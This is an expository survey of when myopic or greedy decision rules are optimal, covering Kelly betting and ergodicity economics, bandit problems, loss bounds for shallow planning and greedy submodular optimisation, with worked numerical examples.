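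Kelly noted that a gambler who bets everything each time has the highest expected capital but will certainly go broke if the game never ends. With probability 1, a gambler who always stakes the Kelly share will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes some other share, and stay ahead. Too large a stake can turn a good bet into a losing one. Someone who always stakes 40% on the bet that wins with probability 0.6 loses about 0.2% a round in the long run.

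Kelly said he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and the average log growth almost certainly approaches its expected value. His reason had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He contrasted this case with that of a gambler whose wife allows him one dollar a week to bet and won't let him reinvest the winnings. That gambler's gains add up instead of multiplying, so he should maximise expected money on each bet.

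Ergodicity economics, a research programme started by the physicist Ole Peters, extends this reasoning. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one person equals its expected value. Wealth that compounds is not ergodic. Fight Finance's *Geometric and Arithmetic Averages* works through a coin game that Peters uses, in which heads turns $1 into $1.50 and tails turns it into $0.60. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round, but one head and one tail turn $1 into $0.90, so a person who keeps betting everything they have loses about 5% a round in the long run.

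Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, propose that people maximise the long-run growth rate of their wealth. This is equivalent to maximising expected log utility if wealth multiplies, and expected linear utility if gains add up. In their account, the shape of the utility function comes from how wealth grows, not from anyone's taste for risk. Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, object that the usual theory is circular, because economists infer a utility function from a person's choices and then use it to derive the same choices. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, Peters adds that if utility functions are arbitrary, people can use them to justify reckless behaviour.

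Some experimental evidence supports the idea that people adapt to the way wealth grows. Meder and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that people's choices fitted roughly log utility when gambles multiplied their wealth and roughly linear utility when gambles added to it. But a person with one fixed utility function for final wealth could choose differently in the two settings, because a gamble's outcome affects later rounds differently in each. The experiment also can't show that anyone ought to maximise growth.

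The economist Paul Samuelson rejected the normative claim in 1971, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*. He agreed that an investor who maximises expected log wealth is virtually certain to end up richer than others over a long enough period. But he argued that it doesn't follow that this maximises expected utility, or even comes close, for someone whose utility is not logarithmic. For every power utility, the log rule is suboptimal over any number of rounds and never becomes a good approximation.

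Fight Finance gives an example from Samuelson with two investments. In each round, the risky one turns $1 into $2.70 or $0.30 with equal probability, and the safer one turns it into $1.44 or $0.81. In the long run, wealth shrinks by 10% a round in the risky investment and grows by 8% a round in the safer one, so an investor with log utility chooses the safer one. But an investor with square-root utility should choose the risky one, because its expected square root of the return is 1.095, compared with 1.05 for the safer one.

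If the same coin decides both returns and the two investors continue for a hundred rounds, the log investor has about a 99% chance of finishing ahead. Yet the risky investment gives the square-root investor about 69 times the expected utility that the safer one would, because the gains are very large in the remaining 1% of cases. More rounds widen this gap in expected utility and also make the log investor more likely to finish ahead.

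The example shows where the two sides disagree. An investor can be almost certain to finish ahead and still have lower expected utility, because expected utility also depends on how far ahead or behind each investor finishes. Many people would find the square-root investor's choice absurd, which is a good reason to doubt that square-root utility describes what they want. But it does not show that everyone should have log utility, since someone who rejects the risky investment may still want to take less risk than the log rule recommends. Kelly conceded that, if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the best stake depends on how much the gambler minds going broke compared with winning a fortune.

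Someone could also choose to maximise a quantity other than growth over a long period. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing average log growth by its standard deviation, which gives steadier growth a higher score. For the bet won with probability 0.6, where the Kelly share is 20%, not betting at all is best by this measure. The choice between the two measures depends on how strongly someone prefers steady growth.

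The long-run advantage can also take many bets to appear. After 100 of these bets, a gambler who stakes 20% has only about a 70% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%, and the chance reaches 94% only after about 1,000 bets. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that the wait can be especially long for risky investments such as new businesses, and shorter when risk is low.

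More recently, the economist Alexis Akira Toda criticised the growth rule from a different direction. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides wealth between shares and a safe asset. The growth rule says to hold a fraction of wealth in shares equal to

(expected return on shares − safe return) / variance of the return on shares

Suppose shares have an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 20%, and the safe return is 2%. To maximise long-run growth, an investor should hold (0.07 − 0.02)/0.2² = 1.25 times their wealth in shares, borrowing the extra quarter. To maximise expected utility, they should divide this fraction by their relative risk aversion. Log utility has a relative risk aversion of 1, so the two fractions are the same, but an investor with a relative risk aversion of 4 should hold only 31% of their wealth in shares.

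Toda points out that this disagreement won't persuade someone who rejects expected utility theory. He objects instead that ergodicity economics makes too few testable predictions, and he asks what it would recommend to a person who also earns a salary and spends money at different stages of life. "Pseudoscience" seems too strong, because Toda grants that the formula for holding shares is testable. But his question is a serious one, since a growth rate for wealth alone doesn't determine how much to spend now and how much later.

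William Ziemba, who has advised investors on Kelly betting, accepts Samuelson's objections as theoretically correct but still recommends the method for some purposes. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections* (Ziemba, 2016) describes a simulation with 700 bets, each returning 1.14 on average for every 1 staked. In 1,000 runs from a starting wealth of 1,000, Kelly betting produced a median final wealth of 17,269. Final wealth exceeded 100,000 in 166 runs, but in 130 runs it was no higher than at the start, and in the worst run it was 18.

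Bettors who staked half as much had a lower median, 8,043, and only one finished with more than 100,000. But only 46 failed to finish ahead, and the worst result was 145. Ziemba notes that for some common kinds of investment, staking half the Kelly share is exactly what someone with utility −1/W should do. For the bet won with probability 0.6, half the Kelly share is 10%, very close to the 10.1% that is best under −1/W.

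## Choices that also bring information

A gambler who bets on cards from a shuffled pack sees every card, whatever the stake. But many agents learn about an option only by choosing it. A diner finds out how good a new restaurant is by eating there, and a shop finds out how customers respond to a price by charging it.

An agent's knowledge is part of the state because it affects the agent's later choices. Two choices can therefore differ in continuation value even if they leave the rest of the world the same, because the agent learns something from only one of them. An agent that follows an immediate-outcome rule gives this difference no weight. It uses whatever it happens to learn, but it never gives up immediate reward to learn more.

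### One try in a hundred rounds

Suppose an agent chooses between two options in each of 100 rounds. Option A always yields 0.5. Option B is equally likely to yield 0.2 every time or 0.75 every time, and one try reveals which.

B's expected pay is 0.475, so an agent that maximises the immediate outcome chooses A. A's payments reveal nothing about B, so the comparison never changes, and the agent earns 50 in total.

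An agent that tries B once does much better. If B yields 0.75, the agent stays with it and gets a total of 75. If B yields 0.2, the agent goes back to A and gets 0.2 + 99 × 0.5 = 49.7. The average is about 62.4.

The value of information is how much it raises expected utility by improving later choices. Here, knowing what B pays raises expected pay by 0.125 in each of the 99 remaining rounds, or about 12.4 in total. Trying B to find out lowers expected pay in the current round by only 0.025, from 0.5 to 0.475. Trying B would be worthwhile even if only one more round followed. With 100 rounds, it would be worthwhile even if B had only a 1.2% chance of being the better option.

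The one-step deviation test detects the mistake, as long as the state includes what the agent knows. Trying B once and then returning to the immediate-outcome rule is enough to obtain the 62.4.

Information is worthless if it can't change a later choice. If B yielded either 0.2 or 0.45, the agent would choose A whatever it learned, so it would lose nothing by following the rule. The same is true in the last round, and whenever the agent will get the information anyway.

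### Settling on the worse option

If B yields 0.75, the agent that never tries it chooses the worse option forever. This is incomplete learning, in which an agent settles on an option that is not the best and its later observations never correct the mistake.

Incomplete learning can happen even if the agent starts with the better option. Suppose a doctor has a standard treatment that works for 50% of patients and a new one that works for either 30% or 80%, with equal probability. The new treatment's expected success rate is 55%, so a doctor who wants the best result for each patient starts with it. If the first patient does not recover, the expected rate falls to 41% and the doctor returns to the standard treatment. Using the standard treatment gives no information about the new one, so the doctor never tries the new one again. A run of failures after one or two early successes can have the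 same effect. If the new treatment works for 80% of patients, there is about a 31% chance that the doctor will permanently abandon it.

Statisticians call problems like these bandit problems, after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) traces them back to the statistician William Thompson's work on dividing patients between two treatments. Researchers long thought the general problem was intractable. Then Gittins and Jones studied the case where options don't change while unused and the agent discounts later rewards over an endless future. They showed that each option then has an index that depends on that option alone, and that always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal.

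With γ = 0.9 and no fixed end, B's index is 0.7, meaning that the agent is indifferent between taking a sure 0.7 in every round and trying B first. Both options are worth 7 in total. B's expected immediate reward is 0.475, so the remaining 0.225 of the index comes from the value of the information gained by trying B. An agent that compared indexes would try B unless A's reward were more than 0.7.

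### Choosing the most informative source

Sometimes an agent gathers information first and earns its reward later, so it never has to give up reward to learn. Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Optimal and Myopic Information Acquisition*, study such an agent. In each period, it takes a fixed number of observations from several sources, and its payoff depends on one unknown number. For example, a voter reads several newspapers before an election to find out how much better one candidate is than the other.

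The myopic rule here is to choose the observations that most reduce uncertainty about the unknown number right away. The target quantity is therefore information instead of reward. The results rest on these assumptions:

- The unknown quantities and the errors in the sources all follow normal distributions.
- Each source reports a fixed weighted sum of the unknown quantities, plus an error.
- The agent needs every source to work out the number it cares about.
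- Payoffs arrive only at the end, so the agent learns nothing from them along the way.

Under these assumptions, Liang and colleagues prove that the myopic rule is optimal from the start if the agent takes enough observations in each period. They prove that it is also optimal from the start, however few observations the agent takes, if the sources contribute separately to reducing uncertainty. An example is when one source reports the number plus several independent biases, and each of the other sources reports one of those biases. They also prove that, for almost all ways of weighting the unknown quantities in the sources, the best policy becomes myopic after a finite number of periods. All three results hold whatever the agent's payoff function and however much it discounts.

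The rule can go wrong when two sources are worth little separately but a lot together. In one example with three sources, the best five observations are four from the first source and one from the second, but the best six are three from the first, two from the second and one from the third. An agent that has taken the best five can't reach the best six, because it has already taken too many from the first source.

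This conflict fades after many observations, because the sources then provide nearly independent information. Another observation from one source mainly reduces the value of observing that source again, so the best single observation is usually part of the best pair.

How long this takes depends on the agent's initial beliefs. An agent that starts out more certain needs larger batches for the first result to apply, because each observation changes its beliefs less. Liang and colleagues give a batch size that is always large enough, but it can be far larger than necessary. In a simple case with three sources that report independent quantities, their formula gives a batch size of 84 observations per period, although one is enough.

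The assumption that the agent needs every source is important. Suppose the voter can consult a neutral but vague report, or either of two newspapers with equal and opposite biases of unknown size. In symbols, the three sources are

X₁ = 0.5θ₁ + ε₁, X₂ = θ₁ + θ₂ + ε₂, X₃ = θ₁ − θ₂ + ε₃

where θ₁ is what the voter wants to know, θ₂ is the bias, and each error ε has a variance of 1. The voter's beliefs about θ₁ and θ₂ are independent, and the variance of θ₂ is more than 3.

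One reading of the neutral report measures θ₁ with an error variance of 4. For one reading of a newspaper, the error variance is more than 4, because the bias adds more than 3 to the variance of 1. The myopic voter therefore reads the neutral report. The voter learns nothing about the bias from it, so the comparison is the same next time, and the voter keeps reading the neutral report for ever. But averaging one reading from each newspaper cancels the bias and leaves an error variance of 0.5, which would take eight readings of the neutral report to achieve. A patient voter eventually reads only the two newspapers.

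### Probing radio channels

When a radio device chooses which channel to probe in each time slot, its choice affects both its immediate reward and what it learns. It finds out whether that channel is good and can transmit if it is, but it learns nothing about the other channels, whose condition may change in the meantime.

Ahmad, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multichannel Opportunistic Access*, prove that it is optimal to probe the channel most likely to be good, under these conditions:

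- All channels follow the same probabilities and change independently of one another.
- Each channel is either good or bad, and the device detects which without error.
- A channel that is good now is at least as likely to be good in the next slot as one that is bad now.

The result holds for any number of channels, with or without discounting. The device doesn't need the exact probabilities. It ranks the channels once, stays with a channel as long as it is good, and moves it to the end of the list when it turns out to be bad.

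The proof puts an upper limit on the value of information. Suppose one of two channels is in fact good and the other bad. If the device probes the bad one, it loses the transmission it would have gained now from the good one, but it learns to move the bad channel to the end of its list. Ahmad and colleagues show that this knowledge can bring at most one extra transmission later, so the benefit never exceeds the immediate loss.

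If a good channel is instead likely to turn bad and a bad one to turn good, probing the likeliest channel is still optimal with up to three channels, or with any number if γ is at most 0.5. With four channels, it can be suboptimal. In one counterexample, a bad channel turns good with probability 0.9, a good one stays good with probability 0.1, and four slots remain. The four channels have probabilities of 0.97, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 of being good now. Always probing the likeliest channel yields 2.401863 transmissions on average, while starting with the 0.98 channel yields 2.402968, which is less than 0.05% more.

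Researchers call problems of this kind restless bandits, because the options change even when nobody is using them. Finding the best policy for them is computationally intractable in general. Niño-Mora reviews many cases in which the myopic rule is optimal, and finds that the proofs typically need strong assumptions, especially that the options are alike. In symmetric networks, for instance, sending the oldest update first keeps information as fresh as possible.

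The rule is harder to justify when the device can gather information that it can't use immediately. Liu, Liu and Ahmad (2013), in *Sufficient Conditions on the Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Opportunistic Channel Access*, consider a device that can probe several channels but transmit on only some of them. If it can transmit on every good channel it finds, the rule is optimal for any γ, provided that channels tend to stay as they are and the number of slots is fixed. If it can transmit on only one, the range of γ for which they prove the rule optimal depends on how many channels it probes. For example, if a good channel stays good with probability 0.8 and a bad one turns good with probability 0.4, their proof covers γ up to 1/3 when the device probes two channels and up to 1/9 when it probes three. The rule may still be optimal at higher values of γ, but in some of their numerical examples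 the best policy uses the spare probes to explore.

Channels can also have more than two levels of quality. *On The Optimality of Myopic Sensing in Multi-State Channels* (Ouyang and Teneketzis, 2013) shows that the rule remains optimal under several conditions, one of which is that the rewards for different levels are far enough apart. If they are too close, the immediate gain from choosing the best channel may not make up for what the device loses later. In the paper's example, five levels have rewards from 0 to 4. Moving up one level gains 1 now, and the condition requires this gain to cover later losses of up to about 0.78.

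### When varied cases do the exploring

In a contextual bandit problem, the agent sees some features of each case before choosing, as a doctor examines a patient before choosing a treatment. The best choice may depend on those features, so the variety of cases can lead the agent to try different options even if it never intends to explore.

Suppose one drug gives every patient a benefit of 5, while a second gives a benefit equal to the severity of the illness, from 0 to 10, times an unknown number. The doctor believes this number is 0.6, but it is really 1. For a patient with a severity of 9, the doctor expects a benefit of 5.4 from the second drug and prescribes it. The doctor learns from the result that the drug is better than expected and starts giving it to every patient with a severity above 5. If every patient had a severity of 6, the doctor would expect a benefit of 3.6 from the second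 drug and never prescribe it, even though it would give a benefit of 6.

*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) proves a general result of this kind for two options whose rewards depend linearly on the features. It measures performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. If the features are varied enough, always choosing the option that currently looks best is asymptotically optimal, meaning that regret grows at the best achievable rate as cases accumulate. Roughly, the features must still vary in every direction among the cases where the agent chooses each option. Linearity also matters because it lets the doctor apply what she learns from severely ill patients to those with milder illness.

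An agent may not know in advance whether its cases are varied enough. The same paper proposes an algorithm, Greedy-First, that starts by always choosing the option that looks best and tests whether it is learning enough. If it isn't, it switches to a standard method that explores deliberately. Its regret grows at the lowest possible rate for any number of options, whether or not the cases are varied enough.

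*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) gives the exact conditions under which always choosing the option that currently looks best succeeds in the long run. The agent knows a finite set of possible reward patterns, one of which is true. The strategy succeeds if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and fails if regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

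The deciding condition is, roughly, that the agent can tell an option is inferior from that option's average reward alone. The 100-round example fails this condition, because a payment of 0.5 from A is consistent with either option being better. Now suppose two cases are equally likely: A pays 0.5 and B pays 0.2, or A pays 0.4 and B pays 0.6. A has the higher expected pay, 0.45 against 0.4, so the agent starts with A. If it receives 0.4, it knows that B pays 0.6 and switches at once.

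Slivkins and colleagues add that almost any algorithm succeeds in the same sense once this condition holds. The rule of choosing the apparent best therefore succeeds because the problem is easy, not because the rule is a good way to learn. Their result also extends to contextual bandits.

### Lasting mistakes under a correct model

In the examples so far, the agent goes wrong by abandoning an option. An agent can also keep adjusting its choices and still never learn how they affect the outcome. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, prove that this happens under a wide range of decision rules, including most myopic ones. They assume that:

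1. The outcome is y = α + βx + ε, where x is the action, ε is random noise with a normal distribution, and the intercept α and slope β never change.
2. The agent knows that the relationship has this form. It starts with normally distributed beliefs about α and β that rule out no values, and updates them by Bayes' rule.
3. Once the agent is nearly certain of α and β, its action changes smoothly with its beliefs.
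4. The action responds to changes in the estimated slope, even if they leave the predicted outcome of the current action the same.

For almost all true values of α and β that meet these conditions, the agent's estimate of the slope settles on a wrong value with probability 1.

A firm that spends effort x on advertising has average sales of 10 + 10x. The effort costs x²/2, so the best choice is x = 10. If the firm instead believes that average sales are 26 + 8x, it chooses x = 8 and expects sales of 90. Actual sales at x = 8 also average 90, so the firm has no reason to change its belief. Its average profit is 58, compared with 60 at x = 10.

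The firm could discover its mistake by varying its effort. But its choices come from its beliefs, and as these settle down, so do its choices. Let D be the gap between the firm's next choice and the average of its past ones, and V the precision of its estimate of the slope. When the firm knows a lot, the gap changes roughly according to

D(next) ≈ (1 + ε/V) × D(now)

The multiplier averages 1, but the gap tends to shrink, as a gambler's wealth can when gains and losses multiply. A smaller gap gives less information about the slope, so the firm's beliefs and next choice change even less. Kaji and colleagues prove that the gap shrinks fast enough that the total information about the slope stays finite.

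They also simulated 2,000 advertisers with these true values. All started with the same beliefs, centred on the truth, and differed only in the random noise they observed. After 5,000 periods, when their estimates had practically stopped changing, 56% overestimated their basic sales and underestimated the effect of advertising, while 44% made the opposite mistake.

Assumption 4 is essential. An agent that only wants to keep the outcome on target can violate it, because any change in beliefs that leaves the predicted outcome on target also leaves the action the same. Kaji and colleagues give an example in which such an agent, starting with fairly accurate beliefs, learns the true slope with probability close to 1. Its small corrections fade slowly enough to keep providing information about the slope.

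Outside data, compulsory experiments or natural variation could also change the conclusion. In the contextual bandit results, for example, the variation comes from the cases themselves, so it doesn't disappear as the agent grows more certain.

The firm does not value information, but agents that do also end up with the wrong slope under similar conditions. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto, 2026) proves this for every optimal policy and every γ below 1. A forward-looking agent may experiment more and earn more, but as its beliefs become more precise, the value of another experiment becomes too small to keep it experimenting.

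In one simulation, the true slope was 1 and the agents planned ahead with γ = 0.6. Those that began with an estimate of 0.5 ended with a median estimate of 0.53, and those that began at 1.5 ended at 1.36. By contrast, an agent that cares only about its average reward over an endless future can learn the truth and still follow an optimal policy, because the reward it loses by experimenting becomes negligible in that average.

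An agent that follows an immediate-outcome rule and settles on a false belief hasn't necessarily lost any expected utility, because the best available policy may also leave it with a false belief. In the 100-round example, an agent following the best policy does learn the truth, because a single try gives up 0.025 in immediate expected utility and reveals everything about B. The advertiser, by contrast, would have to keep paying for experiments that each reveal only a little.

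## How much is lost when the conditions nearly hold

Few real problems fully meet the conditions for exactness. A shop sometimes has too much stock, and a choice usually affects later ones. An agent may still do well to maximise the immediate outcome if it can show that the loss in long-run expected utility is small.

### A bound from continuation values

An action's continuation value here assumes that the agent chooses optimally afterwards. Let δ be the largest difference in continuation value between two actions available in the same state, over all states.

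Suppose an agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward once and then follows the best policy. It gives up no immediate reward. It gives up at most δ in continuation value, which is worth γδ now. An agent that follows the rule for ever can make this mistake at every step, so its total loss is at most

γδ + γ·γδ + γ²·γδ + … = γδ / (1 − γ)

In the farmer's field at γ = 0.9, the best policy is worth 60 from a good field and 54 from a poor one, so δ is 6 and the bound on the loss is 54. The actual loss from always cropping is 32 from a good field and 34 from a poor one.

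The bound is loose because it ignores the rule's extra immediate reward. Cropping a poor field gives up 5.4 in discounted continuation value but yields 2 more in immediate reward than tending, a net loss of 3.4 per season. Discounted over an endless future, that adds up to 3.4/0.1 = 34, the exact loss. In general, if the best immediate reward always exceeds the others by at least *g*, the loss is at most (γδ − g)/(1 − γ), or zero if γδ is less than *g*. At γ = 0.2, γδ is 1.6 and *g* is 2, so this bound is zero, which is correct because always cropping is the best policy.

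Without such a lead, the loss can come very close to the bound. Suppose a machine makes goods worth 1 each day if its owner oiled it the day before, and nothing otherwise. Oiling costs 0.01. An owner who maximises each day's profit never oils it. At γ = 0.9, δ is 1, the bound is 9, and the owner loses 8.9.

### Estimating δ without solving the problem

Finding δ exactly requires finding the best policy, which makes the bound unnecessary, but an upper limit on δ is often easy to find. For example, a farmer with a poor field could copy a farmer with a good field season by season. Their fields would be in the same condition from the second season onwards, so their incomes would differ only in the first, by at most 8. So δ is at most 8 for every γ, and at γ = 0.9 the loss is at most 72, or 52 after allowing for the lead of 2.

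Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, bound the loss using features of the problem itself. Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, restate one of these bounds. For an agent that considers only immediate reward, it becomes

γdκ / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − d))]

Here κ is the difference between the best immediate rewards in the richest and poorest states, and *d* measures how much a choice can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 if it has no effect to 1 if two actions can lead to entirely different states. No policy earns more in a given state than the immediate-outcome rule does, so a better policy must reach richer states more often, which is slow when *d* is small.

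For the field, κ is 8 and *d* is 1, which gives 72 again. If tending restored the field only one time in ten, *d* would be 0.1 and the bound would fall to 38. The true loss would then be zero, because tending would no longer be worthwhile. So a large bound doesn't show that the rule does badly.

These bounds compare the rule with a planner that has a perfect model of the problem. A planner with little data also makes mistakes, and Lefebvre and Durand's results suggest that a shorter horizon can then be better, especially if the agent cannot observe the whole state.

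The bound γδ/(1 − γ) also follows from a more general result in Singh and Yee's *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). They show that an agent that adds an estimate of continuation value to each immediate reward loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) if no estimate is wrong by more than ε. Ignoring continuation values has the same effect as giving every state the same estimate. In the field, an estimate of 57 is wrong by 3 in both conditions, so the bound is again 54.

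Singh and Yee warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent nearly succeeds. Suppose its only reward is 1 for reaching a goal twenty steps away, and γ is 0.5. A policy that never reaches the goal loses about a millionth. If the goal really matters, the discount factor is wrong, and we can't detect that error from a bound calculated with the same factor.

### When more now means more later

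In *Global and Approximate Global Optimality of Myopic Economic Decisions*, Tesfatsion (1980) derives a different bound for agents whose present and future returns rise together. Suppose an agent cares about its return in the final period, but at each step maximises its expected current return, W. Suppose also that the best final return it can still expect is H(W) plus an amount its choice doesn't affect, where H is an increasing function.

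If H is a straight line, the rule is exact. If H is curved, the spread of W matters as well as its average, and the rule ignores the spread. The loss from one such choice, followed by the best possible play, is at most

σ² × C

where σ² is the largest variance of W among the options, and C is the greatest curvature of H (the largest absolute value of its second derivative). If H curves in only one direction, the bound is half as large.

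For example, suppose an investor's final utility is the logarithm of wealth, and the investor can keep 100 or take an even chance of 90 or 111. The gamble has the higher expected wealth, 100.5, so an investor following the one-step rule takes it. The loss in expected utility is 0.0005, and the bound is 0.007. If the gamble leads to 80 or 121 instead, expected wealth is the same, but the loss rises to 0.016 and the bound to 0.033.

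An agent that follows the rule repeatedly can lose up to the bound at each step. To calculate C, it must also know how future returns depend on present ones. Tesfatsion calls this unfortunate from a practical standpoint but argues that any exact bound must take future returns into account.

The condition that H is increasing excludes many of the cases where maximising the immediate outcome does the most harm. The farmer's field is one such case, because a higher income this season leaves it in worse condition for the next.

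### Problems that are nearly separable

In a separable problem, an agent can find the best policy by solving a single-period problem that credits each action with the reward of the state it leads to. Kantawala shows that if the rewards and the probabilities of the next state depart from this structure by amounts proportional to a small number ε, the policy that was best for the separable problem loses at most a constant times ε in average reward per step.

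The proof compares each policy's average reward with and without the departures. Suppose the departures change no policy's average reward by more than Kε. The separable problem's best policy then has an average reward at most Kε lower than before, and no other policy can exceed the old maximum by more than Kε. The loss is therefore at most 2Kε. This argument assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that any state can be reached from any other under every policy. Kantawala doesn't give a formula for the constant, so an agent can't use the result to calculate how much it would lose at a particular ε.

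The loss can also be zero for small departures. The field is separable if tending a poor field pays −2, and always tending then earns an average of 6 a season. Let tending a poor field pay ε more than that. A farmer who alternates between cropping a good field and tending a poor one earns 4 + ε/2 on average, so always tending remains the best policy until ε exceeds 4. In the original field, ε is 2. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover this example, because a farmer who always tends never has a poor field again.)

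The guarantee applies to the policy that credits the next state, not to the rule of maximising immediate reward. Even when ε is zero, a farmer who maximises immediate reward always crops and earns 2 a season, 4 less than under the best policy.

### Choosing items one at a time

In many problems, an agent must choose a set of items, such as sites for clinics or stories for a front page. A greedy rule builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that increases the total value most.

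If each item has a fixed positive weight and the total is the sum of the weights, the greedy rule is exact when the allowed sets form a matroid. This means that they meet two conditions:

1. Removing items from an allowed set always leaves an allowed set.
2. If one allowed set has more items than another, the agent can add some item from the larger set to the smaller one and still have an allowed set. This is the exchange property.

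For example, an editor may print at most two sports stories and two political ones. If one selection has more stories than another, it has more on at least one topic, so the smaller selection has room for another story on that topic. The editor can therefore get the most readers by repeatedly adding the most popular story the limits allow.

No allowed set has a greater total weight than the greedy set because, when each set is ordered from heaviest to lightest, no item in another allowed set is heavier than the greedy set's item in the same place. For example, if another set's third item were heavier than the greedy set's third item, the exchange property would have let the agent add one of that set's first three items to its own first two. That item would have been heavier than the one the agent chose, which contradicts the greedy rule. The same argument works at every place.

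Assigning people to jobs breaks the exchange property. Suppose a restaurant needs a cook and a waiter. Ann is worth 10 as a cook and 9 as a waiter, while Bob is worth 9 as a cook and 1 as a waiter. Following the greedy rule, the owner makes Ann the cook, which leaves Bob as the waiter, for a total of 11. The best assignment, with Ann as the waiter and Bob as the cook, is worth 18, but once Ann is the cook, the owner can't add either of those pairings.

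### Diminishing returns

Items often overlap, so the value of one depends on which others the agent has. A total has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if adding an item to a set never raises the total by more than adding it to a subset of that set. If extra items also never lower the total, and the only limit is on the number of items, the greedy rule secures at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best total. *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) credits this result to a 1978 paper by Nemhauser and colleagues.

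Suppose the agent can choose *k* items. At any point, adding every item in the best set would close the gap between the current total and the best possible total. Because of diminishing returns, at least one of those items alone would close at least 1/k of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After *k* greedy choices, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best possible total, and this fraction is never more than 1/e.

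Suppose a phone company can build two of three masts to serve six villages. The masts would cover villages {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4, 6}. Under the greedy rule, the company builds the first mast, which covers four villages, and then either of the others, which adds one more. This covers five villages, while the second and third masts together cover all six. With two choices, the greedy rule is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of the best total, and here it achieves 83%.

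The company can also check its result without finding the best pair. To the number of villages already covered, it adds the most that any two further masts could contribute, counting each mast separately. The first and second masts cover five villages, the third would add one, and there are no other gains, so no pair can cover more than 5 + 1 = 6.

If the aim is to cover all six villages with as few masts as possible, the greedy rule uses three masts when two would be enough. Golovin and Krause describe a result by Wolsey that, for problems of this kind with whole-number totals, the greedy rule makes at most 1 + log(m) times the minimum number of choices, where *m* is the most that any single item contributes. Here the limit is about 2.4 times the minimum.

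More foresight may not improve the worst case much. According to Golovin and Krause, Feige proved that if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a fraction larger than 1 − 1/e for every coverage problem. "Efficient" here means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

### Choosing after seeing earlier results

The agent may find out how well one item works before it chooses the next. For example, someone placing sensors can see whether each one works before deciding where to put another. Golovin and Krause prove that the greedy rule still secures at least 1 − 1/e of the best expected total if two conditions hold:

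- Given anything the agent may have observed, the expected gain from another item is never negative.
- The expected gain from an item never increases as the agent chooses more items and observes their results. They call this adaptive submodularity.

The greedy agent is compared with the best policy that can also use earlier results. If the agent makes twice as many choices as that policy, it gets at least 86% of the policy's expected total. If it makes the same number of choices as the policy but can only find items with at least half the greatest expected gain, it gets at least 39%.

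The second condition can fail if results are useful only in combination. Suppose a safe has a two-part code, with each part written on a separate note. Either note alone is worthless, but finding one makes the other valuable. Golovin and Krause also point out that their framework doesn't directly cover choices that change the items' hidden states. For example, the guarantee can cover choosing where to put a sensor, which only reveals whether the sensor works, but it doesn't directly cover cropping a field, which depletes the soil.

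### When diminishing returns only nearly hold

Suppose an agent picks two items, one at a time, from a left shoe, a right shoe and two hats. Each shoe is worth nothing alone, the pair is worth 100, and each hat is worth 1. A greedy agent takes the two hats and gets 2 instead of 100.

The submodularity ratio, ρ, measures how close a problem comes to having diminishing returns. It is the sum of the gains from adding items separately, divided by the gain from adding them together, taking the lowest value across all starting sets and groups of items, capped at 1. The greedy rule achieves at least 1 − e^(−ρ) of the best total. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) gives the guarantee in this form, notes that it is the best possible, and credits the proof to earlier work. If each shoe is worth 40 alone and the pair is worth 100, ρ is 0.8 and the guarantee is 55%.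 If the shoes are worthless separately, ρ is zero and there is no guarantee.

The guarantee can also exceed 63% if items overlap only slightly. Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, describes a bound that depends on how much an item's gain can shrink as the agent adds others. If diminishing returns hold and no gain ever shrinks by more than half, the greedy rule achieves at least 79%. As the shrinkage approaches zero, the guarantee approaches 100%.

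Other results cover problems where the order of choices affects the total. These results need care because *A Performance Bound for the Greedy Algorithm* (2024) gives a counterexample to one published bound. The paper also gives a new bound that is easy to compute.

### A good share of the gain, a poor final result

A guarantee about how much an agent gains can be misleading when the remaining error is what matters. Mussmann studies a greedy agent that always chooses the observation that most reduces its expected squared error. Suppose the error starts at 1, the best set of observations would reduce it to 0.001, and the greedy agent's set reduces it to 0.5. The agent has achieved about half the possible reduction, but its remaining error is 500 times larger than necessary.

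Mussmann proves a bound for Bayesian linear regression, a method for estimating unknown quantities from noisy measurements. The greedy agent's remaining error is at most (*h* + 1.58) times the smallest possible, where *h* is the largest ratio, across the available observations, of the agent's initial uncertainty about the measured quantity to the measurement noise. The guarantee is therefore strongest when no single observation is very informative compared with what the agent already knows.

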